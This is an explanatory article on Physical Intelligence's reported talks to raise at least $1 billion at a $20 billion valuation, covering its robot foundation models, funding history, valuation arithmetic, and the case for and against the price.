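# Physical Intelligence's talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation

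## The reported talks and the company

Physical Intelligence is a San Francisco startup that makes artificial intelligence models for controlling robots built by other companies. On 27 October 2026, Rebecca Torrence and Natasha Mascarenhas of Bloomberg reported that it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They reported that two existing shareholders, the investment firms Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the round. A lead investor negotiates the terms on which the others join and usually invests the most. Bloomberg's sources also said the company had no revenue yet.

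The following day, Dina (2026) summarized the report for The Next Web, a technology news site, in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. Dina wrote that the deal would nearly double the company's valuation, which Bloomberg put at $11.5 billion earlier in the year, and that The Next Web had not verified the report. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the same price and the same two investors in its profile *Physical Intelligence*, and dates its information to 27 October. Neither piece is independent confirmation of the talks. The public information about the deal comes from a few people who spoke to one newsroom, and people close to a funding round often have a stake in which valuation is reported.

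On 13 October, two weeks before the Bloomberg story, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers through a test version of an API, which lets them train and run the models over the internet. Bloomberg's sources said this had raised investors' interest. The company's website describes the service and lists backers but does not mention the talks.

Several details that affect the price are not public. Bloomberg's $20 billion may or may not include the new money, a difference of at least $1 billion, and nobody has published the terms attached to the shares. No outlet had reported by early December 2026 that the deal had closed. In late November Sacra still said the company was in talks, and DefiLlama's *Physical Intelligence*, a financial data tracker entry updated on 23 November, listed a May 2026 round as the latest. The lack of a reported closing is only weak evidence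 of trouble. The company's previous round took about eight weeks from the first Bloomberg report, on 27 March, to the closing date that DefiLlama gives, 21 May, and early December is less than six weeks after the October report.

### The company

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) names four of the founders: Karol Hausman, the chief executive and a former staff research scientist at Google DeepMind; Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning at Stanford; Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley; and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe. Komo's directory entry, *What is Physical Intelligence?*, lists seven founders and about 200 employees in February 2026. Other reports had put the staff at about 80 a month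 earlier, so the headcount is uncertain. The company is small for a $20 billion valuation, which would come to $100 million per employee even with 200 employees.

Physical Intelligence says it aims to build a model that will "control any robot to do any task". *Physical Intelligence is reportedly in talks to raise $1 billion, again* (2026) quotes Levine's shorter description to TechCrunch: "Think of it like ChatGPT, but for robots." The comparison also applies to the business. Like OpenAI, which does not run the law firms and software companies that use its models, Physical Intelligence does not plan to run every warehouse or laundry that might use a robot. It wants to supply its model to companies working on robotic construction, robotic surgery and warehouse automation. In the post that launched its API, it argued that each of these would take an entire company to get right.

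Some competitors are building both robots and the AI that controls them, including Tesla, with its humanoid Optimus, and the startup Figure AI. By staying out of hardware, Physical Intelligence avoids paying for factories and can in principle sell to any robot maker. Its costs are still considerable, and Sacra lists research, robot demonstrations to train on, computing power, and engineers to support many kinds of machine. The company also depends on others, because it earns nothing from a model until somebody else has a robot that does useful work with it.

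Physical Intelligence has prominent investors. Its website thanks Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, OpenAI, CapitalG (a growth fund belonging to Google's parent, Alphabet) and the venture firms Bond, Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital, Redpoint Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Thrive Capital. The list leaves out Avenir, which Bloomberg calls an existing backer, but it is probably just incomplete, since it also leaves out Index Ventures and the fund manager T. Rowe Price, which Bloomberg reported as investors in 2025. OpenAI put money into the company in 2024, but Dina now counts it among the rivals because it is hiring for robotics.

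### What a robot foundation model is

Most factory robots follow a fixed program. An engineer works out the movements for one part in one position, and the robot repeats them thousands of times. This works well for welding car doors but badly for folding laundry, because no two shirts land on the table in the same shape. A robot foundation model is an attempt to replace the separate programs with one large AI model, trained on data from many robots and tasks and meant as a starting point for many uses. The idea comes from language models, where one model can translate a letter or summarise a contract.

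Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take in camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to pack chocolates into a box, and output movements. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) cites Sacra's figures for the system at the time. The model had 3 to 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the leading language models. It took about a tenth of a second to predict the next 50 steps of movement. A separate layer of software then turned the prediction into commands for the particular robot's joints, within limits on force and speed.

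A customer would normally fine-tune such a model before using it, which means training it further on examples of the job collected on the customer's own robot. The commercial hope is that a model that has already learned to grasp, lift and place things will need far fewer examples than one trained from scratch. The company introduced its first general model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), in October 2024, followed by π0.5 in April 2025, π0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026.

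### What a $20 billion valuation means

The $20 billion figure is a valuation of Physical Intelligence, and nobody has offered that amount for the company. In a venture round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors. The valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, so selling a few percent of the company sets a valuation for all of it.

The multiplication can use the share count from before the sale or from after it. The first gives the pre-money valuation and the second the post-money valuation, and the difference between them is the cash that came in:

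post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new investment

investors' share = new investment ÷ post-money valuation

If Physical Intelligence raised exactly $1 billion, the investors' stake would depend on whether the $20 billion valuation includes the new money. If it does (a post-money valuation), the existing company is worth $19 billion and the investors get 1/20 of the shares, or 5%. If it doesn't (a pre-money valuation), the company is worth $21 billion after the investment and they get 1/21, or about 4.8%. The difference is small because the raise is small compared with the valuation, and it would grow if the company raised more than the $1 billion minimum.

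Two earlier Bloomberg stories suggest that the October figure is post-money, meaning that it includes the money raised. Bloomberg Law's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) says that the valuation in its headline is post-money. So does Bloomberg Law's report on the March talks, *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion Value* (2026). This is a guess, and the October figure could be pre-money.

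The unpublished share terms could matter more than that. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which commonly entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything if the company is sold. If somebody later bought Physical Intelligence for $5 billion, an ordinary 5% stake would bring in $250 million, while an investor who had paid $1 billion for a 5% stake with a standard right to repayment would recover the full $1 billion. An investor with that protection can agree to a higher price than it would pay for ordinary shares, and the headline valuation values every share at the price of the best-protected ones.

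### Funding history

If the deal closes on the reported terms, it will be the company's fifth round in under three years. The step-up in the table is each valuation divided by the previous one.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Step-up | Includes the money raised? | Who gave the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (seed) | $70 million | about $400 million | Thrive Capital | – | Not stated | Press reports |
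| November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion (about $2 billion pre-money) | Jeff Bezos, Thrive Capital, Lux Capital | 6.0 | Yes | The company |
| November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | CapitalG | 2.3 | Yes | Unnamed sources |
| May 2026 | about $1.05 billion | $11.5 billion | Not known | 2.1 | Probably | Bloomberg; unnamed sources for the March talks |
| October 2026 (talks) | at least $1 billion | about $20 billion | Avenir and Lux Capital, in talks | 1.7 | Not stated | Unnamed sources |

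Physical Intelligence has confirmed only one of the five valuations. In November 2024 it confirmed to CNBC that it had raised $400 million at a post-money valuation of $2.4 billion, according to NBC New York's *Jeff Bezos and OpenAI invest in robot startup Physical Intelligence*. Some listings, including DefiLlama's, give $2 billion for the same round, which is the valuation before the $400 million was added. The names of the lead investors in both 2024 rounds come from SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Physical Intelligence raises $400M to create a brain* (2024), which credits The New York Times for the larger round.

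SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos-backed Physical Intelligence raises $600M to improve its AI robot brains* (2025) reported that the company had not officially disclosed the 2025 round when the news broke. The round itself is not in doubt, because within days The Robot Report quoted two CapitalG partners on why they found the company's approach "transformative" and reported that the money would go to data collection, partnerships and hiring. But The Robot Report took the $5.6 billion valuation from Bloomberg.

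DefiLlama is the only source for the 2026 date and amount in the table. It puts the valuation at $11 billion, while Bloomberg puts it at $11.5 billion. In March, TechCrunch, also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund was set to take part and that Lightspeed Venture Partners was in talks to do so.

Part of each step-up is simply the new cash. The November 2025 valuation was 2.3 times the previous one, but $600 million of it was money the investors had just paid in. Without that sum the company was worth $5 billion, or 2.1 times the earlier figure. The same correction brings the May 2026 step-up down to about 1.9, if the $11.5 billion is post-money. For the reported October price it hardly matters, since $19 billion and $20 billion are both about 1.7 times $11.5 billion. Over the whole period the headline valuation would have grown fiftyfold, while the value of a share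 bought in the seed round would have grown roughly thirtyfold. (This ignores any shares issued to staff, which would lower the second number.)

The company's valuation has been rising by smaller multiples but larger dollar amounts. The headline figure rose by $2 billion between the two rounds of 2024, and would rise by $8.5 billion between May and October 2026. Investors have put in much less cash. Komo's *How much has Physical Intelligence raised?* puts the first three rounds at a total of about $1.07 billion. The May round roughly doubled that, and another $1 billion would bring the total to about $3.1 billion.

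Two earlier leaks about Physical Intelligence's fundraising give some idea of how far to trust the current one. Before the November 2025 round, The Information's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence in Talks to Raise at $5 Billion Valuation* gave the exact pre-money value of the eventual deal. In March 2026 Bloomberg's sources spoke of more than $11 billion, and Bloomberg later reported a price of $11.5 billion. Neither leak overstated the price. But two cases are not many, and we can learn little from them about talks that collapse, which may never reach the press. It seems fair to treat $20 billion as a price that serious investors were discussing in October, and $11.5 billion as the last price anyone is reported to have paid.

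### Revenue

When a company has sales, investors often compare its valuation with its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A startup that took in $5 million last month has a run rate of $60 million, even if it sold nothing in the eleven months before. The measure suits fast-growing companies, because their revenue for the last full year is a poor guide to their present size, but it makes any company that has just had an unusually good month look bigger than it is. Skild AI, a rival that also makes software for other companies' robots, said in September 2026 that its run rate had passed $100 million.

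Physical Intelligence has no revenue figure to offer, if Bloomberg's sources are right, but MoveTheNeedle.news describes the company's models as already deployed with partners that fold laundry and pack orders. Both accounts can be true if the partners are running trials and not yet paying. Sacra points out that the API announcement sets no standard price per robot and no standard contract, so it is also unclear how the company would charge.

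## The case for a $20 billion price

Physical Intelligence's founders and investors have explained in interviews, podcasts and essays why they think the company could become very valuable. None of them argues for $20 billion in particular. Put together, their statements make an argument of six steps, each of which depends on a condition:

1. Every new use for a robot currently takes its own company, which has to build its own AI. This matters to the price only if the AI is a large part of the cost.
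2. A general model removes most of that cost, provided that customers can adapt it to a new job with little extra data.
3. Cheaper starts bring more users, whose robots produce more varied data than the company could collect alone. The users have to be willing to share it.
4. The new data improves the model for every user. For that, experience from one customer's job has to help with another's.
5. Physical work is a far larger market than software, so even a small share would be worth a lot, if robots can do the work for less than people charge.
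6. An early leader is therefore worth buying before it has sales, as long as the lead lasts and the leader can charge for it.

### The cost of starting from scratch

In TWIML AI's *The Robots are Coming*, Levine says that anyone who wants to tackle a new robotics application has to start "an entire company around it" or a research lab. Physical Intelligence (2026) made a similar point in a February post, *The Physical Intelligence Layer*. While someone with an idea for a language app can send requests to an existing model, someone with an idea for a robot has to write the controllers, build a data system and train the models before starting on the application itself.

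Conventional automation, which needs a separate program for each task, has a similar problem. *Laying the Foundation for a Billion Robots* (2025), an essay by Emergence, one of the company's investors, puts the cost of deploying a standard arm in heavy industry at $150,000 to $200,000, about as much as the arm itself.

Hausman's evidence that intelligence is the bottleneck comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, he points out that teleoperated robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago. The machines could already make the movements, but they lacked the intelligence to direct themselves. This is a good argument that the hardware is capable, but a robot that can clean a house under remote control may still be too expensive, or break too often, for commercial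 use.

Physical Intelligence's launch post for its API, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), lists finding the right use and building the right hardware among the difficulties. A general model would spare specialist companies the AI research, but they would still be needed for that other work.

How much research the model would save depends on how easily it adapts. CapitalG, announcing its investment in November 2025, described a business that pays for the base model once and then fine-tunes it for countless uses with minimal data. Emergence wrote that early pilots had cut deployment times from months to days. Hausman goes further, claiming that one model trained on all robots and all tasks will outperform any specialist system, according to a summary by Peak XV, a venture firm that hosted a talk by him.

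Some of the evidence for that view comes from a project about a year before the company was founded. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine says the team, led by his co-founder Quan Vuong, asked 33 other robotics labs to donate their data, trained one model on all of it and sent the model back to a few labs that had agreed to test it. The labs' tasks included routing cables and taking out the trash. Each lab compared the shared model with the system it had been developing for its own robot, and the shared model's success rate was 50% better on average.

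The labs ran these tests themselves, against systems they had spent a long time tuning, so the result is hard to dismiss. But Levine says the tasks would look "pretty dumb" on video, and a 50% improvement could mean the success rate rose from 40% to 60%, which is still far too low for a paying customer.

Levine gives a more recent example of how little data a new task needs. In autumn 2025, Benjie Holson, a former colleague from Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, published a list of tasks he expected to be hard for robots, including washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine says Physical Intelligence solved almost all of them by collecting a little specialized data, with no new research.

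### Use, data and better models

The founders often talk about a "flywheel". Robots do useful work, and the company records their successes, their failures and the corrections people make. It trains the next model on these recordings, and the better model can do more kinds of work, which brings in more data. Hausman says the cost of collecting data this way is "basically negative", because the robots are doing something valuable at the same time. He expects this to become a bigger source of data than the internet.

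For this reason Levine cares less about when general-purpose robots will be finished than about when the loop will start, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

Adding robots does not always produce more useful data. Levine thinks a model learns little more from some repetitive tasks after a few hours. He wants jobs that robots already do fairly well but still fail at in ways nobody predicted. Khalatbari makes a similar point in a Lux Capital essay in *The Age of Embodied Intelligence*, citing Saman Farid, chief executive of the robot supplier Formic, who thinks 90% of robot training data is noise and models learn only from the unusual cases. A thousand robots packing identical boxes might therefore be worth less to Physical Intelligence than fifty robots in fifty different businesses.

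The loop has worked for at least one customer. Weave, a startup whose robots fold laundry, found that including its data in the model's initial training halved the number of times a person had to step in per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. But for the loop to favor a single supplier, Weave's data has to help other customers too, such as a company that packs groceries or makes coffee, and this result only shows that it helps Weave. Otherwise each customer could get much the same benefit by training its own model.

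In the Sequoia interview, Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at the company, described a coffee-making robot that pressed down the grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. Between 30 and 50 corrected attempts fixed the problem. When asked whether this also made the robot better at folding boxes, he said that in this case it didn't, and that the company had something "more like a repeatable recipe".

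The evidence of sharing is better at other stages of training. Springenberg says the part of the system that predicts whether an attempt will succeed improved when the team added data from other tasks. Khalatbari points to experiments in the π0.5 paper, where performance fell significantly when the researchers left out data from other kinds of robot. Pooled data seems likely to give every customer a better starting point, but it is much less certain that the final corrections for one job help at all with another.

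Patel's harder objection is that huge numbers of people use language models, yet no obvious flywheel has appeared for the companies that make them. Levine replies that one is close to working, and that in a sense it already exists, since developers study how people use their models and adjust them. He also thinks robots have an advantage because a badly folded shirt is easy to see and fix, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. That is a reason to expect cleaner feedback from robots, but it doesn't guarantee that the company with the most users will stay ahead.

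### The size of the market

CapitalG calls human physical labor "the largest addressable market in history" and says that employers and households spend tens of trillions of dollars a year on it. Emergence starts with the market for installing and programming industrial robots, which is worth over $30 billion, and treats the rest as a later opportunity. CapitalG's figure is several hundred times larger. An investor at a $20 billion valuation would mostly be paying for the market beyond industrial robots, which does not exist yet.

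Levine compares the model to the operating system of a personal computer, which let people put computers into refrigerators and cars. He argues that if anyone could load a model onto a new machine and get a decent first attempt at a task, people would invent uses that nobody has thought of, and that these would matter more than improvements to warehouse automation.

Even a thousandth of CapitalG's figure would be tens of billions of dollars a year, though for all robot AI companies together. Patel estimated in 2025 that language-model companies took in $20 billion to $30 billion a year, roughly the same share of what the world spends on knowledge work. Levine declined to predict what share robots would reach.

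The weak point of the argument is the price of the robots. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, cites Anthropic research which found that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US work time today. Better software could raise that percentage by cutting the cost of setting up and supervising a robot, but the customer would still have to buy and maintain the machine.

The case for buying early follows from the data loop. If each new user makes the model better and a better model attracts more users, an investor who waits for sales figures will have to pay far more, or will find that the winner no longer needs the money. When CapitalG announced its own investment at a $5.6 billion valuation, it called Physical Intelligence "the clear leader" and the only company with the team, technology and approach for the job, but it could have said the same at almost any price.

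Lux is in talks to co-lead the new round, but Khalatbari's essay, which praises Physical Intelligence at length, concludes that "intelligence is becoming cheap, but embodiment is not". If that is true of robot intelligence, it is an awkward view for an investor in a company that sells only the intelligence.

### The comparison with language models

Much of the confidence in a general robotics model comes from the success of general language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor and could do many tasks without separate training for each (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*). The investors expect the same in robotics, with one broad model overtaking the many narrow ones.

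Levine says this might happen because a model with enough varied experience starts to combine what it knows. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use for pronunciation, although it has almost certainly never seen a recipe written that way. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot once picked up two T-shirts by accident, started folding one, and threw the other back into the bin when it got in the way, which the team hadn't known it would do.

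It is harder to say how far along robotics is. Lee dates its "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, an early vision-language-action model. Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026), a podcast episode with Vuong, reports that the Physical Intelligence team calls its present work the GPT-1 moment. That would put robotics in 2026 at an earlier stage than Lee puts it in 2023. The difference matters to anyone waiting for sales, because GPT-1 came out in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

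The comparison is weakest on data. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), most of it text that people had put online for other reasons. Nobody has a comparable store of robot movements, as Hausman, Khalatbari and Emergence all acknowledge. The company has had to create its own, largely by paying people to guide robots through tasks. In 2025 Levine guessed that its collection was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on both images and text, and said nobody knows how much data would be enough.

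The founders answer that their models build on one already trained on data from the internet, so a robot does not have to learn from scratch what a plate is. Levine also thinks researchers exaggerate the cost of real-world data because they would rather avoid the tedious work of collecting it. In his view, that work is no harder than building a house or a bridge.

While preparing π\*0.6, however, the team found that collecting more demonstrations of the same kind stopped improving performance on its three test tasks. Performance improved again when the robots also learned from their own attempts. So the company needs deployed robots for the quality of its data as well as the quantity, and the comparison with language models depends heavily on the flywheel.

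### Research before revenue

Sequoia, one of the company's backers, asked Hausman in the same interview what he would sell. "The real answer is we don't know yet," he said. It might be a model, a complete system or even robots.

He says he is waiting because robotics startups begin with a grand vision, then choose a first application to bring in money. They cut corners to make it work and soon do nothing else, as with a company that only picks items off warehouse shelves. The Generalist, a podcast that interviewed him, summarizes his thesis as a need to resist every commercial pressure to specialize. Levine adds that expanding too early wastes money, because a company may spend months collecting data that a better method would have made unnecessary. He says investors understand that the work will take a long time.

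The company also gave away some of its early models. Hausman says this let outsiders find out what the models could do, and that people found more uses for them than the team had imagined, including driving, farming and surgical robots.

The founders' timetables vary widely. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with Hausman and Groom, gives a target of 98% to 99% reliability before consumer use and calls 15 years a realistic timeline. A few months later, Levine told Patel that his median estimate for a robot that runs a household by itself was five years, and that he hoped to have something useful in the world within one or two. By late 2025, Hausman said the first valuable commercial deployment, which he had expected to take about five years, had already happened.

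None of these is a date for revenue. In May 2026 Levine still described the company's own deployments, a box-folding robot at a chocolate factory and a coffee robot in the office, as experiments. Hausman's early milestone is an encouraging sign for the technology, but the company reportedly still had no sales about a year later.

Waiting also has a drawback if, as the founders argue, deployment is the best source of data, because the company can't collect that data without customers. The API avoids this by putting the models to work in many businesses while letting others choose the applications. That may be why the test version raised investors' interest in the round, as Dina reports from Bloomberg's sources. More than a dozen companies had early access, including Formic, which is also in Lux's portfolio, so Lux may know better than most outsiders how well the models work.

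## The case against a $20 billion price

People who doubt the price fall into two groups. Technical skeptics think current methods won't give robots dependable hands soon. Financial skeptics may accept the technology but still think $20 billion is too much for the company. Either group could be right while the other is wrong. The models might work well but earn little because rivals sell something just as good, or human-like hands might stay out of reach until the 2040s while robots with simple grippers do plenty of paid work.

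### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded Roomba maker iRobot, has been building humanoid robots since 1992. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that the successes robotics companies hope to repeat relied on both huge datasets and careful preparation of the data. Before speech recognition, image labeling and language models took off by learning from those datasets, people had put the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineers, who had worked out what a listener needs to hear. Image systems keep neighboring pixels together and look for the same patterns throughout the picture. Language models start from writing, which already divides speech into reusable pieces.

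There is no established way to record, store and play back what a hand feels, so a model that learns from video gets no touch data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

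Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. The usual method trains a robot to choose its next movement from its current sensor readings. He suspects that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, which a robot would have to learn differently.

Brooks mainly criticized Figure AI and Tesla, which were training humanoids on videos of people. Physical Intelligence doesn't build humanoids, and it has relied heavily on teleoperation, which records the robot's own movements. These differences only partly answer his criticism, because he says the touch data from teleoperation is very crude. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also names vision-language-action models among the technologies he considers overhyped.

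Teleoperation is also a good reply to Brooks. The people steering the house-cleaning robots in Hausman's Sequoia Capital example saw through cameras and felt little or nothing through the controls, so a rich sense of touch can't be essential for that work. It may still make the work faster. The woman with numb fingertips did light her match, but a robot that takes four times as long as a person is much harder to sell. Brooks, answering a reader, said that speed was not his point and that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all.

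Physical Intelligence has tested something close to that claim. It tried tasks from Holson's list, the one Levine mentions, which Brooks had cited to show how far robots had to go. (Holson now works with Brooks at the warehouse robot company Robust.AI.) The company reported "initial solutions" at Holson's hardest level in three of five categories, using less than nine hours of data for most tasks. In the other two categories, where its robot was physically unable to do the hardest task, the company reported solutions at the middle level. This is strong evidence that robots can learn such tasks without human-like hands. But the company also said the results were often inconsistent, so they are little evidence that a customer could depend on the robots.

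Brooks has not softened his forecast in 2026. In the January scorecard, he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the middle of the year, kept 2030 as the earliest date for dexterous robot hands to be generally available and 2040 as the date he hopes for.

Brooks is more optimistic about simpler machines. He expects "enormous" markets for specialized grippers that handle fruit, clothing or small parts, and says a suction gripper might learn from cameras alone, since the cup adapts to the object by itself. He has a stake in this too, as Robust.AI sells robots on wheels and has had to pitch to investors who preferred humanoids. A company whose model runs many kinds of robot could do well in those markets. But if Brooks is right, it will be at least a decade before robots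 can do most of the human labor in CapitalG's market estimate.

### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, makes a different argument, which is about the amount of data. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, reasons as follows:

1. Take the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
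2. Convert them into the time a person would need to read and view them, which comes to about 100,000 years.
3. Compare this with the largest dataset of teleoperated robot movements reported at the time, about one year of recordings.
4. Assume that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as the language model, and that collection continues at about one year of data per year. The robot will then be ready in 100,000 years.

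The conversion in the second step is easy to check for text. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or 390 tokens a minute. Someone reading day and night at that speed would read about 205 million tokens a year and about 20 trillion in 100,000 years, which is a plausible training set for a large model. Goldberg took the 100,000 years, the skeptics' best-known number, from a 2024 post by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence.

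The last step is the weakest, because companies can add robots. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would produce 100,000 years of data in ten years. Collection has already sped up. Scale AI, which supplies training data, gathered more than 100,000 hours of recordings (over 11 years' worth) in less than a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

The size of the gap also depends on what you count. In the table, the amount needed stays at 100,000 years, or 20 trillion tokens, and only the figure for robot data changes. The table uses the venture firm Bessemer's estimate, cited by Peike Li, of all the usable robot-manipulation data in the world. The last two rows are based on the roughly 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence collected for π0, on the assumption that one camera took ten frames a second.

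| Robot data | How much there is | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest dataset, as Goldberg counts it | 1 year | 100,000 times |
| All usable data, on Bessemer's estimate | 300,000 hours, or 34 years | about 3,000 times |
| π0's data, at one token per frame | 360 million tokens | about 55,000 times |
| π0's data, at 300 tokens per frame | 108 billion tokens | about 190 times |

A model breaks each image into hundreds of tokens, which may be why Levine's guess of 10 to 100 times is so much lower than Goldberg's. But counting every token overstates how much useful data robots have, since two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. How much a robot learns from an hour of recordings matters more than any of these totals, and nobody knows how to measure it well.

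No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Physical Intelligence's founders expect them to need less, because the company's models build on one already trained on internet data. Goldberg expects robots to need more, and says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that training them is much more complex.

### Ways to close the gap

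*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on a robotics newsletter, answers Goldberg with a calculation of its own. The target is 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of the dataset behind Meta's Llama 2 language model. At one useful token per frame and ten frames a second, a single robot would need over 6,000 years. Allowing for idle time and useless recordings, the post raises this to 70,000 years and then divides:

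70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for human video = 0.7 years

The post puts the cost at about a billion dollars, which is what Physical Intelligence reportedly wants to raise. But the tenfold gains from simulation and video are guesses based on individual experiments, and they multiply only if the two methods teach a robot different things. Goldberg doubts that either helps much with handling objects. In his editorial, he says a simulation error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water, and that researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. Training on human video has since produced encouraging results. Without the two tenfold gains, the same thousand robots would need 70 years and, at a billion dollars a year, $70 billion.

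The robots would also have to do varied work in varied places, as the post stresses. Goldberg says his company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of recordings in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. By his count, that is more than 20 times the dataset in his headline calculation, but it comes from a narrow set of jobs.

Goldberg proposes combining machine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make robots reliable enough to sell. The robots can then collect data while they work. This is close to the flywheel that Physical Intelligence describes, and Goldberg agrees that models which learn everything from data will eventually win. He disagrees about how soon that will happen and whether a company can start the flywheel with learning alone.

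In the 2025 interview, he said robots would not be performing surgery or working as butlers within ten years. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview from January, predicts steady progress from one application to the next rather than a sudden leap. If so, companies that specialize in one job may reach paying customers before a company that sells a general model.

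Other roboticists are divided over whether data will solve robotics. Six of them debated the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, as MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes. Goldberg says most roboticists still favor conventional engineering, while many investors are "completely sold" on data.

### Paying before there are customers

Physical Intelligence's valuation has kept rising even though the company has reportedly had no revenue, so customers haven't yet tested what its product is worth. Each round has given earlier investors a profit on paper, and each price makes the next one seem reasonable.

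A company without revenue can still be valuable. If Physical Intelligence had a one-in-ten chance of being worth $200 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing, $20 billion would be a fair price, ignoring the wait and dilution from later share sales. But nobody can check those odds. An investor who is just as impressed by the robots but puts the chance at one in thirty could offer a third as much.

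The price an investor should accept depends heavily on how long the wait is. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed at which businesses adopt the results. He saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway in 1987, and driverless taxis are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. He says software often takes 20 years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. For an investor who wants 20% a year, a five-year delay means the company has to be worth about 2.5 times as much at the end. So even if the robots eventually work, $20 billion could be too high if they take as long as technical skeptics expect.

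Even people who sell robots have tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz runs Weave, the laundry company that uses Physical Intelligence's models. In a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes in his scorecard, Dogrusoz compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer. He thought they were the right idea but the technology wasn't ready. He was talking about humanoids in general, not the model his company uses.

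### Existing investors leading the round

Avenir and Lux Capital, the two firms in talks to lead the round, already own shares. It could be a good sign that they are considering putting in more money at a much higher price, because existing investors often see accounts and test results that outsiders don't.

It could also mean that no outsider would pay as much. An existing investor has a reason to accept a high price, because it raises the reported value of the shares it already owns. Suppose a fund owns 5% of the company and invests another $200 million. Its old shares were worth $575 million at the $11.5 billion valuation. If the $20 billion includes $1 billion of new money, those shares are now worth $950 million, and the fund can show its own backers a gain of $375 million without selling any shares.

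That gain is only on paper, while the fund pays $200 million in cash. If the company is worth half the price, the new shares are worth about $100 million, and the fund recovers only about 5% of the overpayment through its old stake. An existing investor can make its results look better for a few years this way, but doing so is expensive if the fund doesn't believe in the company.

The company's history suggests that a round led by existing investors isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. Thrive Capital led the first round and co-led the second, and the valuation still more than doubled in the third. For the October 2026 talks, it would help to know how much of the money is coming from new investors. If they supply most of it after seeing the accounts, who leads the round matters much less.

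### Too much money for one idea

The clearest official warning about a robotics bubble came from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. In November 2025 its spokesperson Li Chao said the humanoid industry had to balance "the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles" (Capital Brief, *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector*). More than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency wanted to keep similar robots from flooding the market and squeezing out real research. The agency still backed the industry, and promised to support research and places to train and test robots.

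The warning applies only indirectly to Physical Intelligence, which makes no robots. A glut of cheap robots might even help it, since the price of a robot is one of the main obstacles to using the company's models. But if many robot makers fail, Physical Intelligence loses possible customers.

Investors are crowding into robotics outside China too. *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* (Dina, 2026) reported that Genesis AI, which also makes robot models, was discussing a $3 billion valuation a year after its seed round. The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* put the deal at about $6 billion. Such reports are not always reliable. When the manufacturing company Hadrian was reported to be in talks at a $7.5 billion valuation, it called the number "inaccurate" (Dina, 2026, *Hadrian $7.5bn valuation*).

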